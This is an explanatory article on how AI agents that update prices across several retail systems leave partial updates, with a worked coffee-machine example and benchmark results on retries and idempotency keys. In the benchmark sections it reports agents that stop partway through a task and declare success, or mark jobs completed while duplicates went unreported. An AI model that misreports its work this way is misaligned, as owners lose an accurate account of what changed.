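# Consistency failures when one AI agent writes to several business systems at once

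## One price, many systems, and an agent that writes to them

Retailers that sell through more than one channel store each product's price in several places. A database at head office holds the official price, and there are copies in the web shop, the tills, the listings on outside marketplaces, the feeds behind product advertisements and the table a support chatbot uses to answer questions. A price change must be made in every copy, and the copies rarely change at the same moment. A *partial update* occurs when a change meant for several systems takes effect in only some of them. Until someone repairs it, the retailer is offering the same product at two prices.

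Shops had this problem long before AI, but some businesses now have an AI agent change their prices. Unlike the programs that copy prices between systems on a schedule, an agent works out the steps anew each time.

### Where the copies are

The *shown price* is the price a buyer sees on a page, label, listing, message or chatbot answer. The *charged price* is the price the buyer pays at the till or checkout. In all but the smallest shops, the two come from different places, so they can differ without anyone intending it.

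In Dynamics 365 Commerce, Microsoft's retail software, for example, staff set up the master data at headquarters, and each physical or online store works from a separate database that holds only what that store needs to sell. The software tracks which records have changed at headquarters, packages the changes on a schedule and puts the package in central storage. A separate batch job later inserts it into the store's database. So even when nothing goes wrong, headquarters always has the new price for some time before the till does. Microsoft also offers a real-time service for cases such as price lookups, but most operations run on the local copy. A till that had to contact headquarters before every sale couldn't be used for sales whenever the connection dropped.

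Even the master record can hold several prices for one product. Microsoft's *Retail sales price management* lists three places to set a price: on the product itself (the base price), in a trade agreement (for one customer, a group or everyone), and in a price adjustment (usually a markdown). A trade agreement always takes precedence over the base price. If someone raises the base price from $200 to $240 while an old trade agreement at $200 still covers every customer, the write succeeds but everyone still pays $200. Each store also has its own setting for whether prices include sales tax, so two buyers can pay different amounts for the same stored price.

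Other copies of the price are stored outside the company. A merchant who advertises through Google uploads a price for each product, and Google's crawler visits the merchant's page to check that the two match. Google's *How to fix* guide to mismatched prices lists timing differences between the website and the uploaded data as a common cause. A mismatch can lead Google to disapprove the product or suspend the whole account. Once the merchant has fixed the price, the next crawl may take hours or days. For in-store listings, Google's *How to fix* guide tells merchants to update the page and the data source at the same time, which is hard to do exactly because the two copies are on different companies' computers.

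Someone also has to replace the paper label on the shelf by hand. The National Conference on Weights and Measures, an American standards body, published a survey of 7,462 price inspections, covering 419,237 items, that officials in 26 states carried out in January and February 2024. Shops failed 23% of the inspections. Under the inspection procedure described by NIST, the US standards institute, a shop fails when more than 2% of the checked items are charged at a higher or lower price than the one shown. Another 1,508 shops passed with some errors, so roughly 43% of the inspections found at least one wrong price. Dollar General, an American discount chain, has argued in court that a perfect match between shelf and scanner is "virtually impossible", according to Axios' *Ohio is a hotspot in dollar store overcharging scandal* (2025). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the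 survey also suggests that people and ordinary software leave many prices mismatched. An agent's error rate therefore has to be compared with theirs rather than with zero.

Retailers often want different prices in different places. In one of Microsoft's examples, the same jeans cost $50 in Boston and $70 in Manhattan. An update is partial only when the change was supposed to reach a system and didn't, so a program that flagged every pair of unequal prices would also flag intentional differences like this one.

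### What an agent does differently

An *agent* here is a language model that can call tools. A *tool call* is a request to one system, such as "set the web price of this item to 240". *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the standard loop. The model receives its instructions and a task, then responds with one or more tool calls. Ordinary software carries them out and returns the results. The model then makes further calls or writes a final answer. The loop treats each call separately, so if four calls succeed and a fifth fails, the four changes stay in place.

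A scheduled copying job does the same thing every night because its designers fix in advance which tables and fields it copies. It can be wrong, but it tends to be wrong in the same way each time, so an engineer can find the fault and remove it. An agent decides anew on every run which systems to write to, in what order, and what to do if a reply doesn't arrive.

Yagubyan tested how consistently six models use tools by giving them 19 office tasks, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Across repeated runs, the sequence of tools had an average similarity score of 0.87, where 1 means identical, and the arguments (the details the model fills in for each call) scored 0.69. The agents got 90.2% of runs right where the tool sequence was most stable and 61.2% where it was less stable. Some of that gap probably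 reflects vaguer tasks, which made the agents less consistent. But the failures were concentrated in missing or wrong tools, and in a price change, a missing tool call leaves the old price in one of the systems.

Variation in the arguments did no measurable harm, since most of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" for "alice". That is less reassuring when one of the arguments is the price, although copying a stated figure is presumably easier than composing a search query. The wording of the task also affected the arguments more than the choice of model did. An agent told to "put the coffee machine up to $240" has to work out which systems to update unless the instruction also names all five.

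These were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact figures shouldn't be read as the error rates of late 2026, but the variation has not gone away. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani and Chong (2026) observe that agents in identical states may call different tools or follow different strategies. They used a measure of this divergence as a training signal, which cut variation between runs by up to 30.9% on one benchmark and up to 50.5% on another, though much of the variation remained.

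Retries also differ. Microsoft's sales-upload jobs keep a counter so that they skip records the receiving system already has. A language model may repeat a call because the first one timed out or the reply was ambiguous. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) adds a third reason, which is that the earlier call may have dropped out of the text the model can still read, so the agent repeats the write because it no longer has a record of it.

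An agent can be better than a fixed program because it can read an unexpected error message and find another route, where a scheduled job would stop. A shop can also combine the two by letting the agent write only to the master record and leaving the copying to scheduled jobs. This removes much of the variation in the systems those jobs reach, but they may not reach a marketplace listing or a chatbot's price table.

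### Shops where agents set the prices

The best-documented case is Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 and handed to an agent called Luna. Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported that Luna chooses what the shop sells and sets its prices. Customers pick up a phone to ask about an item or buy it. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes a customer who tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and failed.

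Luna's prices and answers pass through several systems. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna gave the price of a tungsten cube as $225 and its cost as $162. It said its tools include Square for the kiosk, Stripe for payments and a set of internal databases. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's early weeks, Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day, including pricing and website updates, mostly without human input. It also mentions buggy tools and a checkout tool that broke.

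Both accounts are a language model's description of its own work, so their claims of independence should be discounted somewhat. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that humans still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. Luna has also been less consistent than a scheduled job, which applies the same rule every night. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten a policy it wrote itself when it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

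Andon Labs gave a second agent, Mona, a lease, a budget and full operational authority over a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In September the company began offering its business-running agent, Pion, to outsiders through a waiting list. The accounts of Andon Market describe broken tools and wrong answers on the phone, but no case where a price changed on the kiosk and stayed the same in a database. They are therefore evidence that the setting exists, but they provide little information about how often an update stops halfway.

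### Three ways to get a price wrong

Suppose a shop means to charge $240 for a coffee machine. The agent might misread the instruction and write $24 into every system, in which case all the copies would match but be wrong.

The agent might also have the right figure but enter it in only some of the systems. This partial update is hard to spot from inside any one system, because $200 and $240 are both plausible prices for a coffee machine. It can happen without an error message. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer is left with a flight but no hotel. The paper also distinguishes an agent that forgot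 a step, which it classes as a planning failure, from one that declared the job finished without knowing whether a required step had worked. Either can leave a partial update, and whoever fixes the agent needs to know which one happened, though the buyer can't tell.

The remaining possibility is that every system holds $240 and the shop misstates the price to a customer. Luna told Sherwood News that its voice agent, Wren, had given customers wrong information and made promises the shop couldn't keep. Claudius, an earlier agent that ran a shop at Anthropic, let customers talk it into giving out discount codes and then let others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted.

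When a chatbot quotes the wrong price, a partial update is easy to confuse with a misdescribed price. If the chatbot quotes $200 because its price table still holds $200, it has read the table correctly, and someone has to update the table rather than rewrite the chatbot's instructions.

The remedies overlap, but each misses some errors. A manager who approves the figure before the agent writes it will catch the mistaken $24, but will miss a partial update, because the figure was right. Comparing the systems afterwards will catch the partial update, but not a wrong price that was written to all of them. Neither check covers what a voice agent told somebody on the phone. A customer who was shown one price and charged another has much the same complaint whichever of these errors caused it, so the law on mistaken prices is relevant to all of them.

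### The coffee machine

Suppose a shop stores prices in five systems: the master record, the web shop, the tills, a marketplace listing and the chatbot's price table. All five list a coffee machine at $200. The owner tells an agent to raise the price to $240 everywhere. The agent writes to the web shop and then to the marketplace, and both confirm the change. It then sends the new price to the tills, but the request times out. The run ends before the agent has written to the master record or the chatbot's table. The paper label on the shop floor still reads $200, because staff replace it only once they know the tills have changed.

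*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) warns in its rules for agents that a write that timed out may already have taken effect. Trofimov and Novikov also distinguish what happened from what the agent observed. The tills hold either $200 or $240, but the agent doesn't know which. The shop's buyers therefore need two columns, one for what happened and one for what the agent observed.

| Buyer | Shown price | Charged price if the tills still hold $200 | Charged price if the tills hold $240 |
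|---|---|---|---|
| Buys in the web shop | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| Buys on the marketplace | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| Reads the shelf label, pays at the till | $200 | $200 | $240 |
| Asks the chatbot, then buys in the web shop | $200 from the chatbot, $240 on the page | $240 | $240 |
| Sees the web page, then buys in the shop | $240 on the page, $200 on the label | $200 | $240 |

If the tills kept the old price, the shop loses $40 on every machine it sells over the counter, but in-store customers have no reason to complain. If the tills have the new price, every buyer who trusted the label pays $40 more than it showed, which is the kind of error price inspectors look for. In both cases the chatbot's customer has a grievance, because they were quoted $200 and then saw $240 at the web checkout.

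The repair is harder because the master record still holds $200, so it disagrees with every system that took the owner's new price. A nightly job that copied the master record to the other systems would make all five systems agree again, but at $200, erasing the increase.

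## How an update reaches some systems and not others

In the coffee-machine example, a timeout left the agent unsure whether the tills held $200 or $240. The request may have been lost, or the tills may have updated the price and sent a reply that never arrived. The request may also be waiting in a queue, in which case the tills hold $200 now and will change to $240 in a minute. The agent gets the same error in every case, so the write has an *unknown outcome*.

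A write *commits* when it becomes permanent and visible in the system that received it. A *late commit* happens after the sender has stopped waiting. Checking the system can't rule out a late commit. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a query can report the current state accurately while an older request is still on its way. For example, an agent could check the tills at 10:00, find the old value of $200, and report that the change had failed, only for the change to commit by 10:02. Benchmarks such as LIMBO and UndoBench test the separate problem of how to recover.

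### When a system drops, delays or rewrites the price

Systems can also fail in ways that produce a clear error, or no error at all.

| Cause | What the agent observes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Request refused | An error | The old price is still in place |
| Rate limit reached | Errors from some point in the run onwards | Earlier products have the new price, later ones the old |
| Request lost | A timeout | The old price is still in place |
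| Reply lost | A timeout | The new price is in place |
| Late commit | A timeout, then the old price if it checks | The new price will appear later |
| Batch stops halfway | One error for the whole batch | Some products have changed |
| Request received but not yet processed | Success | The old price is still in place, perhaps for good |
| Cache or search index lags | Success, then possibly the old price if it checks | The database is right, but buyers see the old price |
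| Automation rewrites the price | Success | The system holds a price nobody asked for |

Refusals are the easiest to deal with because the error correctly reports that the update failed. Rate-limit errors are accurate too, but they start partway through a job. Marketplaces and shop platforms cap how many requests a client may send in a given period. If an agent is changing prices on 2,000 products and reaches the marketplace's cap after 600, the other 1,400 keep their old price there unless the agent waits and tries again.

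Many systems also accept a batch of changes in one request. As Zhu and colleagues note, a system can change some records in a batch before it returns an error, so an agent that takes the error to mean nothing changed will be wrong about those records. They also distinguish replies that confirm a finished write from replies that confirm only receipt. A marketplace may return "accepted" for a price change and still reject it an hour later, when it processes the request.

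A *cache* is a stored copy of data that reduces queries to the database, and a *search index* is a copy arranged for fast lookup. Both can keep the old price after the database has the new one. *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* (2026) measured this problem by reading from the stores where agents keep facts for later use while those stores were being updated. Without protection, 1.66% of 12,010 scheduled reads returned contradictory versions when the writes were spaced out, and 2.36% did when the writes came in bursts. Two protective methods eliminated the conflicts. A chatbot that looks up prices in a similar index could find both $200 and $240 for the same machine, though the rate would depend on how often the shop changes its prices and how quickly the index updates.

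Two systems may disagree only because an update is delayed. *FinalityBench* (2026) simulates an order whose events reach a payment processor, a ledger, an order-management system and a bank at different speeds. With no faults, the four records agree once the delays have passed. When there is a fault, it looks different in each system. If the settlement message arrives twice, the processor's record looks normal, but the ledger posts the money twice. A half-committed settlement is visible only inside the ledger. An agent that reads only one system can't tell these cases apart.

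Changes made by automations are harder to spot because every call the agent makes succeeds. Business software lets staff attach rules that run whenever a record changes. For example, a rule might stop any price from rising by more than 10% in a day. The agent writes $240 and receives a success message, and the rule then resets the price to $220. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ServiceNow, a widely used system for running company IT, with more than 4,000 such rules and 55 longer automated workflows. In one of its examples, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee and sees only that its calls worked. The first assignment takes the employee over a limit, so one workflow lowers their security clearance, and a second workflow then acts on any equipment that requires the old clearance.

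Reading the agent's command in advance wouldn't reveal the problem either. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) built test cases in which the submitted database command is correct, but a database trigger makes an additional change.

### When the agent leaves something out

An agent may not know that a copy of the price exists. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a test from the automation company Zapier, gave agents jobs that run across 47 simulated business apps. The agents often assumed that data was in the obvious place, such as the customer database, and gave up when it was in a spreadsheet instead. Prices also appear in places with no price field, such as a sentence on a help page or an unsent promotional email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' stored memory, argues that correcting a fact in the main record is fairly easy, and that the hard part is carrying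 the correction to everything derived from it.

Agents also drop steps from long tasks. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) attributes this to models losing track of earlier text, especially in the middle of a long exchange, and then making decisions that contradict it. In *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (2026), a set of 1,150 office tasks, the commercial models completed about 35% of tasks that took a human expert four steps and under 20% of those that took sixteen. When the researchers gave three weaker models a plan written by a person, success on the hardest kinds of task rose by 14 to 35 percentage points. The models could carry out the steps reasonably well but were bad at working out what the steps were. For a price change, this suggests giving the agent a written list of the systems to update.

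Sometimes the agent works from a *stale read*, a value that has changed since the agent read it. If a manager raises the coffee machine's price from $200 to $220 in the morning and an agent with the old figure then applies a 20% increase, it will write $240 instead of $264. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task where a related mistake is possible. A spreadsheet lists two euro-to-dollar rates, 1.10 from 10 January and 1.30 from 25 January. An agent converting a €120,000 deal gets $156,000 with the newer rate and $132,000 with the older one.

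An agent can have the current price and still enter it in the wrong units. Some payment systems store amounts in cents, so an agent that writes 240 everywhere will set a price of $240 in four systems and $2.40 in the fifth. Prices will also be wrong, though less noticeably, if a field is meant for pre-tax amounts or euros. The agent may also update the wrong product. Zapier's task includes three customers with nearly identical names, and Gupta and colleagues attribute 73.5% of the errors they analysed to models confusing a readable name with the system's identifier. If the agent changes the wrong coffee machine, two products are mispriced, because the right one keeps its old price.

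An agent may also stop early and say it has finished. Shepard and Salimans found that models given a list of items, such as twelve emails or eight sales leads, often handled some of them correctly and then wrote a summary as if they had done them all. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model they tested, declared success in 72% of its failed runs, compared with 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those models date from the spring of 2026, but the finding is still a good reason not to treat an agent's closing message as proof that the prices changed.

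Two agents can also cause a mismatch when one reads a value that the other is about to change. Suppose one agent is raising the coffee machine's price from $200 to $240 while another prepares a 10% weekend discount for the marketplace. The second agent reads $200 before the first has written anything, and afterwards posts $180 instead of $216. Each agent acted correctly given what it had read. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a case from server maintenance, where one agent copies a setting from a live service to its test version while another agent is still repairing the live one. This breaks an *invariant*, a condition that must always hold. Here, the condition is that the test version matches the live one.

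A shop could run its agents one at a time, but that is slow. It could also give each agent its own products, but that requires knowing in advance what each agent will need. Sun, Wang and Li (2026) observe in *Agentic Transaction* that this is often impossible, because agents discover what they need as they go. Some newer software isolates agents from one another while they work.

### Five writes at 99%

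Suppose that each write succeeds 99% of the time and that failures are independent, so that one failure makes another no more likely. The chance that all five writes for a product succeed is

0.99^5 = 0.951, or 95.1%.

The other 4.9% of changes are incomplete. In a run of 2,000 products, that is about 98.

Almost all of the 98 products are wrong in exactly one system. The chance that one write fails and the other four succeed is 5 × 0.01 × 0.99^4, or 4.8%, which accounts for 96 of them. The other two are wrong in more than one system. The chance that all five writes fail, leaving a product at its old price in every system, is one in ten billion.

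With ten copies of each price instead of five, the number of incomplete products would rise to about 191. More reliable writes would reduce the number. If 99.9% of writes succeeded, the five-system shop would have about 10 incomplete products, and at 99.99% it would have about one.

Real failures are often not independent, though. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of being down for the whole run and otherwise works perfectly. The average is still 98 incomplete products per run, but about 95% of runs have no errors, and roughly one run in twenty leaves all 2,000 products partly updated. Such a run is much worse for the shop than one with 98 scattered errors, but it is easier to notice, because checking any one product in all five systems would reveal the outage. If 98 errors were scattered among the 2,000 products, someone who checked 20 at random would have only about a 63% chance of finding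 any.

A failure is less harmful when it stops all five writes for a product. If the agent loses its connection before it starts on a product, the product keeps its old price everywhere. If each product had a 1% chance of this and nothing else failed, 20 products in the run would miss their increase, but none would have two prices.

Agents' own mistakes also seem to cluster. *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) is a July rerun of the office tasks by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, passed 79% of the individual checks on the final data and 51% of whole tasks. Tasks have 5.3 checks on average, so if failures were independent, the model should have completed about 29% of them (0.79^5.3). Part of the gap between 29% and 51% arises because some tasks have far more checks than others, but much of it is probably because failures tend to occur together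 in the same tasks.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If it had had that same chance on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on about 0.03% of the tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. The model could do some tasks every time and kept failing at others. An agent that mishandles the currency on one imported product will therefore probably mishandle it on the others, so the shop's wrong prices are more likely to be clustered than evenly spread.

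### How often agents miss a write

The recent measurements come from simulated offices and help desks, so they apply only roughly to price changes. The closest is the retail part of the test by Li and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft. It has 98 tasks, such as changing or refunding part of an order, set in a company with 11 backend systems. A task takes 4.4 actions on average, and the agent passes only if the final data is correct, with nothing missing or extra. Kimi K3 succeeded in 82.2% of attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 80.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 71.7%. These models are about one generation behind the best of December 2026. Retail was the easiest of the five business areas tested, possibly because models have seen so much about ordinary online shopping.

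Across all five areas, the agent looked up what it needed and then left out a required change in only 2.9% of failed attempts, averaged over the models. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 0.8%. About 80% of failures involved trouble with tools, where the agent failed to recover from an error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed something but left the data wrong. Each failed attempt received a single label, so the larger categories probably include some missed writes. Still, recent models seldom seem to forget to act, so a shop should probably worry more about what they do after a write fails.

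An agent can send the customer an acceptable reply and still leave an error in the data. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a Salesforce benchmark dated 2 December, tested 16 systems on 555 customer-service and sales tasks. The systems completed between 64.3% and 83.6% of them. In one run, the agent put through a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was fine, and its actions and their order passed the checks. The error showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. Across the 16 systems, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the task.

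Scores on tasks that cross several apps have risen rapidly. In April 2026, the best model completed 9.9% of tasks on AutomationBench, which grades only the final data. On Zapier's current leaderboard, the top models score from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. Open-weight models scored between 26% and 55% on the easier public tasks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

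Agents have difficulties besides crossing between apps. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) confined each of its 420 tasks to a single business function, such as finance or procurement, and the best of 124 combinations of model and software still failed about a quarter of them. Every combination did best on tasks with one direct request.

That last result matters for price changes because the benchmark designers mostly set out to write hard tasks. Shepard and Salimans deliberately buried instructions in inboxes and added misleading records. When they tried simple tasks with explicit instructions, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weakest models they tested, scored 97%. An instruction that gives the product's identifier, the price and all five systems is much closer to those simple tasks than to the hard ones. Agents do considerably worse when vaguer instructions leave them to find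 the systems themselves.

Clear instructions don't reveal hidden side effects. Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 long tasks in their ServiceNow environment, averaging 13 steps. When the models saw only the tools' ordinary replies, they reached the stated goal in 22% to 38% of tasks, but they did so without breaking a company rule in only 2% to 8%. When the researchers showed them a log of every change in the database, including those made by automations, the share completed without breaking a rule rose to between 14% and 30%.

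The models tested were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. Current models would almost certainly score higher. The effect of the log should outlast these scores, because even a stronger model can't detect a hidden automation without checking the record afterward.

Artificial Analysis has published newer figures on unwanted changes. Its version of Zapier's test, described in *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), divides the checks into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which hold at the start and must still hold at the end. In July, models broke between 0.46 and 1.26 guardrails per task. Gemini 4 Neon leads the current results on the *AutomationBench-AA* page, achieving 94% of the objectives. Its score falls to 79.3% when objectives count only if the agent broke no guardrail.

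## Retrying when the agent cannot tell whether a write took effect

After the timeout in the coffee-machine example, the agent can't tell whether its request to the tills was lost, took effect or is still on its way. If it sends the request again, the change may happen twice, and if it doesn't, the change may never happen.

A careful agent starts with a *read-back*, a query to see what the system now holds. If the tills show $240, the write took effect, but if they show $200, it could still commit late.

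### Two proofs about retries

How risky a retry is depends on the write. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $240 is idempotent, but charging a customer's card or adding 20% to a price is not. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, the September 2026 paper that introduced the LIMBO benchmark, proves two results about retrying writes that aren't idempotent.

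An agent can't guarantee exactly one execution by reading back unless it knows how long a request can stay in flight. The proof compares two cases. In one, the request is lost. In the other, it takes effect after a delay δ. If the agent always finishes the job when the request is lost, it must resend the request within some time T of the timeout. Now suppose δ is longer than T + λ, where λ is the time a committed write takes to show up in a query. Until the agent resends, every query returns the same result in both cases. The agent can't tell them apart, so it also resends when the request is only delayed. The original request then takes effect as well, and the change happens twice.

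Waiting longer before resending does not rule out duplicates. An agent that checks for an hour before it resends will still duplicate a write that stays in flight for two hours. Never resending avoids duplicates but leaves the job undone whenever the request was lost. The agent can avoid both problems if the service guarantees that no request stays in flight longer than some limit Δ. It can then wait until Δ + λ has passed, read once and know whether the write took effect. Few services publish such a limit.

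The other result concerns the *idempotency key*, a label sent with a write so that the receiving system can recognise repeats. Suppose the service carries out the write for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The agent resends the request with the same key until it gets an answer, which confirms that the write has happened, and the service's rule ensures that it happened only once. If the original request arrives an hour late, the service recognises the key and doesn't repeat the write. For a batch of changes, the proof also requires the service to resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

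The idempotency key works because it combines two guarantees that are easy to get separately. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, points out that a client can get "at most once" by sending a request a single time and "at least once" by repeating it until a confirmation arrives. The client needs the receiver's help to get both.

### How often agents duplicate a write

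LIMBO measures how often agents make mistakes when they can't tell whether a write took effect. It simulates six services (social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment) and gives agents jobs such as billing several customers for an invoice. It then injects one of twelve kinds of fault, including late commits and requests that the network delivers twice. Each run is graded against a record of every write that took effect, so a double charge is detected even if the agent later refunds it. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models.

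The table shows the share of runs in which a write happened more than once. The last two columns come from a separate experiment with four models, one of them fairly weak. Normally only billing and one social network accept keys, but in the last column every write that needs a key accepts one.

| Fault | Six strongest models | Four models, few keys | Same four, keys everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
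| Write succeeds, reply lost | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
| Write succeeds, server reports an error | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 56% | 61% | 9% |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 74% | 7% |

When a write succeeds but the reply is lost, strong models nearly always read back, see that the write worked and continue without retrying. Two weaker models duplicated the write in 18% of these runs. This check fails when the write commits late. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn post, got a timeout, listed the recent posts, didn't find its own and published it again. The original appeared 90 seconds after the agent had sent it. The agent reported that it had completed the job.

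Models differed on late commits. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of them and Grok 4.7 duplicated 72%. In one successful run, Astra published its post once, where Opus had published twice, because it asked the simulated human operator instead of guessing. But when the network delivered a request twice, eight of the nine models had a duplication rate of 74% or 75%. The agent sees an ordinary success message in that case, so even a better model has no sign of the duplicate.

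Agents that waited before resending did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute after a late commit produced a duplicate. Nearly all were using services whose queries lag behind their writes, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error. But the lag only starts when the write commits. If a post commits after 90 seconds and takes another three minutes to appear in the listing, an agent that looks three minutes after the error won't find it.

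A misleading read-back was worse than none. The six strongest models duplicated 28% of the non-idempotent writes they could check immediately and 31% of those they could check after a lag, but only 13% of those they couldn't check, where they usually asked the operator. Giving a shop's agent a price query may therefore make it more confident but no more accurate, unless the query also reports pending changes.

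Giving agents the option to attach a key to every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents attached one in 98% of runs without being told to. The experimenters also tested ordinary software that retries failed requests automatically, before the model receives an error. These automatic retries cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Many programming libraries retry this way by default, so a shop should check whether its own does.

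These figures may slightly understate how often agents duplicate writes, because every instruction in LIMBO ended by asking for each action to happen exactly once. When the experimenters removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back could resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. A shop owner asking for a new price probably won't think to include such a sentence. The services were also simulated, so the results don't show how common late commits are at a real marketplace or till provider.

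### The cost of waiting

Waiting works well if the maximum delay is short and known. When every late request in LIMBO took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before reading back had the request execute exactly once in 99% of runs. The average run took 3.8 simulated minutes instead of 2.9.

The experimenters then varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours. A five-minute wait achieved exactly one execution in 67% of runs. A one-hour wait raised this to 84%, but the average run then took about 50 minutes. Agents with keys on every write and no waiting software reached 92% in under a minute. The experimenters chose the distribution of delays, so the percentages would differ elsewhere, but any fixed wait will miss delays that outlast it.

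### Reports of success

LIMBO's agents ended each job by filing a report with a status and a list of any operations they weren't sure about. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent marked the job as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% of them it also listed nothing as uncertain, so an owner reading the report would have had no reason to look further.

In this failure, the agent has usually done everything on its list, unlike the agents in Zapier's test, which stopped partway through and said they had finished. The agent's report may even have been accurate at the time, because the late write hadn't taken effect yet. Telling the model to be honest won't help much here, but the software around the agent can keep its own list of writes that timed out and add that list to every report.

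### Ways for a key to fail

In LIMBO's late-commit runs where keys were available everywhere, none of the 432 retries that reused the write's original key produced a duplicate. The duplicates that still occurred came from 56 retries where the first attempt had no key and two where the agent made up a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one. A key added only on the retry doesn't prevent a duplicate, because the service can't match the retry to the first attempt.

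Software can avoid both mistakes by choosing the key itself, but it has to choose well. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the content of the action:

key = hash(agent, type of action, content, time bucket)

If the key is a *hash* of the request and the current time period, meaning a short code computed from that longer text, identical requests in the same period get identical keys. If the period is an hour, a request sent at 9:59 and its retry at 10:01 get different keys, so the service doesn't recognize the retry as a repeat. A longer period creates a different problem for prices. Suppose the owner raises the coffee machine's price from $200 to $240 in the morning, changes it back at lunch and raises it to $240 again in the afternoon. The morning and afternoon requests get the same key, so the service treats the second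 as a repeat and returns the morning's success message, but the price stays at $200. It's safer to create one key for each intended change, save it before sending anything and reuse it only for retries of that change.

Keys also don't record whether a write happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by running an agent, crashing its software at chosen moments and then restarting it. The full system used keys, kept a durable list of pending actions and checked the target's records after a crash. It repeated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. With only the check switched off, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came just after a write, the restarted software couldn't tell whether the write had happened. In a shop, the till would have the right price, but the agent couldn't safely go on to the next system because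 it wouldn't know that the price had been updated.

This protection slowed the software. Xu's full system handled about a seventh as many actions as the version with the least protection. A shop that changes a few thousand prices a night can probably tolerate that slowdown.

### Failures before, during and after a write

A low success rate after a fault could mean that the agent recovers badly or that it couldn't do the task even without the fault. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by running each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. It counts recoveries only among pairs where the normal run succeeded.

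The main study used two small Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. In its faulty runs, the reply was lost after the write had taken effect. The models completed 84% of the normal runs. When they completed a normal run, they completed the matching faulty run without duplicates only 47% of the time. Results from models this small are weak evidence about current agents, but two larger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in just 21% of cases with a plain retry rule that resent a request up to three times after any error. That result reflects the rule at least as much as the models' judgement, and it agrees with what LIMBO found about automatic retries.

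The larger models also supplied the comparison of fault timing, on four tasks that involve several steps. These are the shares of pairs in which the agent recovered:

| Recovery method | Fault before the write | Fault during the write | Reply lost after the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend after any error | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Resend with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then resend if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

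If the failure happens before the write, nothing has changed, so resending is safe and the retry method hardly matters. If it happens after the write, checking whether the write took effect before resending helps a lot. Idempotency keys look useless here mainly because most of the services ignored them. When Sah and colleagues made the services in all twelve test tasks honour keys, recovery after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97%.

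The middle column is the most relevant to a partial update. Each task had stopped with some of its steps done, and resending the whole task conflicted with the results of those steps. Checking helped in only one of the four tasks, a deployment, where a query showed that the new version was already in place and the agent could go on to the next step. In another task, the query didn't show the half-finished upload. In a third, a leftover lock file blocked every new attempt, and the method had no permitted way to remove it. Four tasks is a very small sample, and the researchers added the checking method after the main study. But a price change across five systems has the same structure, and a key on each write won't show the agent which writes remain.

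### When a retry is justified

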